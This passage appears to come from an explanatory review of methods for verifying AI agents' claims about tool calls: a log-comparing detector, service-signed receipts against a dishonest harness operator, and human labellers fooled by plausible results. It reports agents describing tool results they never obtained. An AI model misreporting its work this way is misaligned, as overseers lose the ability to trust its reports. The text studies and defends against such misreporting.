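In a separate sample of 435 reports, 37.2% contained at least one such claim. Yang, He and colleagues' detector, which uses GPT-6 Astra, compares each claim with the agent's records and looks for the kinds of error they had identified. It found 87.0% of the false or unsupported claims, and 90.9% of its alarms were correct. The same model found only 59.7% when it was just asked to look for unfaithful claims. The detector did much better than Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's lenient judge, but that judge used an older, smaller model and different instructions.

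### Who keeps the log and who reads it

All of these checks assume that the harness operator is honest. The operator controls both the log and the key, and so could invent a result and sign it. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that the service being called sign a receipt instead. The weather service would sign with its own private key, and anyone could verify the signature with the matching public key, which can't create signatures. Signing and encrypting a receipt takes the service about 0.45 milliseconds, and verifying it takes 0.28, not counting network delays. Figuera acknowledges that no services have adopted the scheme. Until most do, a missing receipt is weak evidence that a call never happened.

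Someone also has to check the log. Gurram had three people label agents' answers using only a description of each task. Their majority label disagreed with a program that checked the calls and results on 18 of 85 answers. In eight of those 18 cases, the people accepted a plausible result described by an agent that had run no tool. Rerunning the simulated tools supported the program in 16 of the 18 cases and the people in none.

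Finally, the harness has to keep the original results in structured form, because a tag no longer matches if summarizing changes even one character of the result. The harness can still give the model a summary, as long as it stores the full calls and results separately for the checker.
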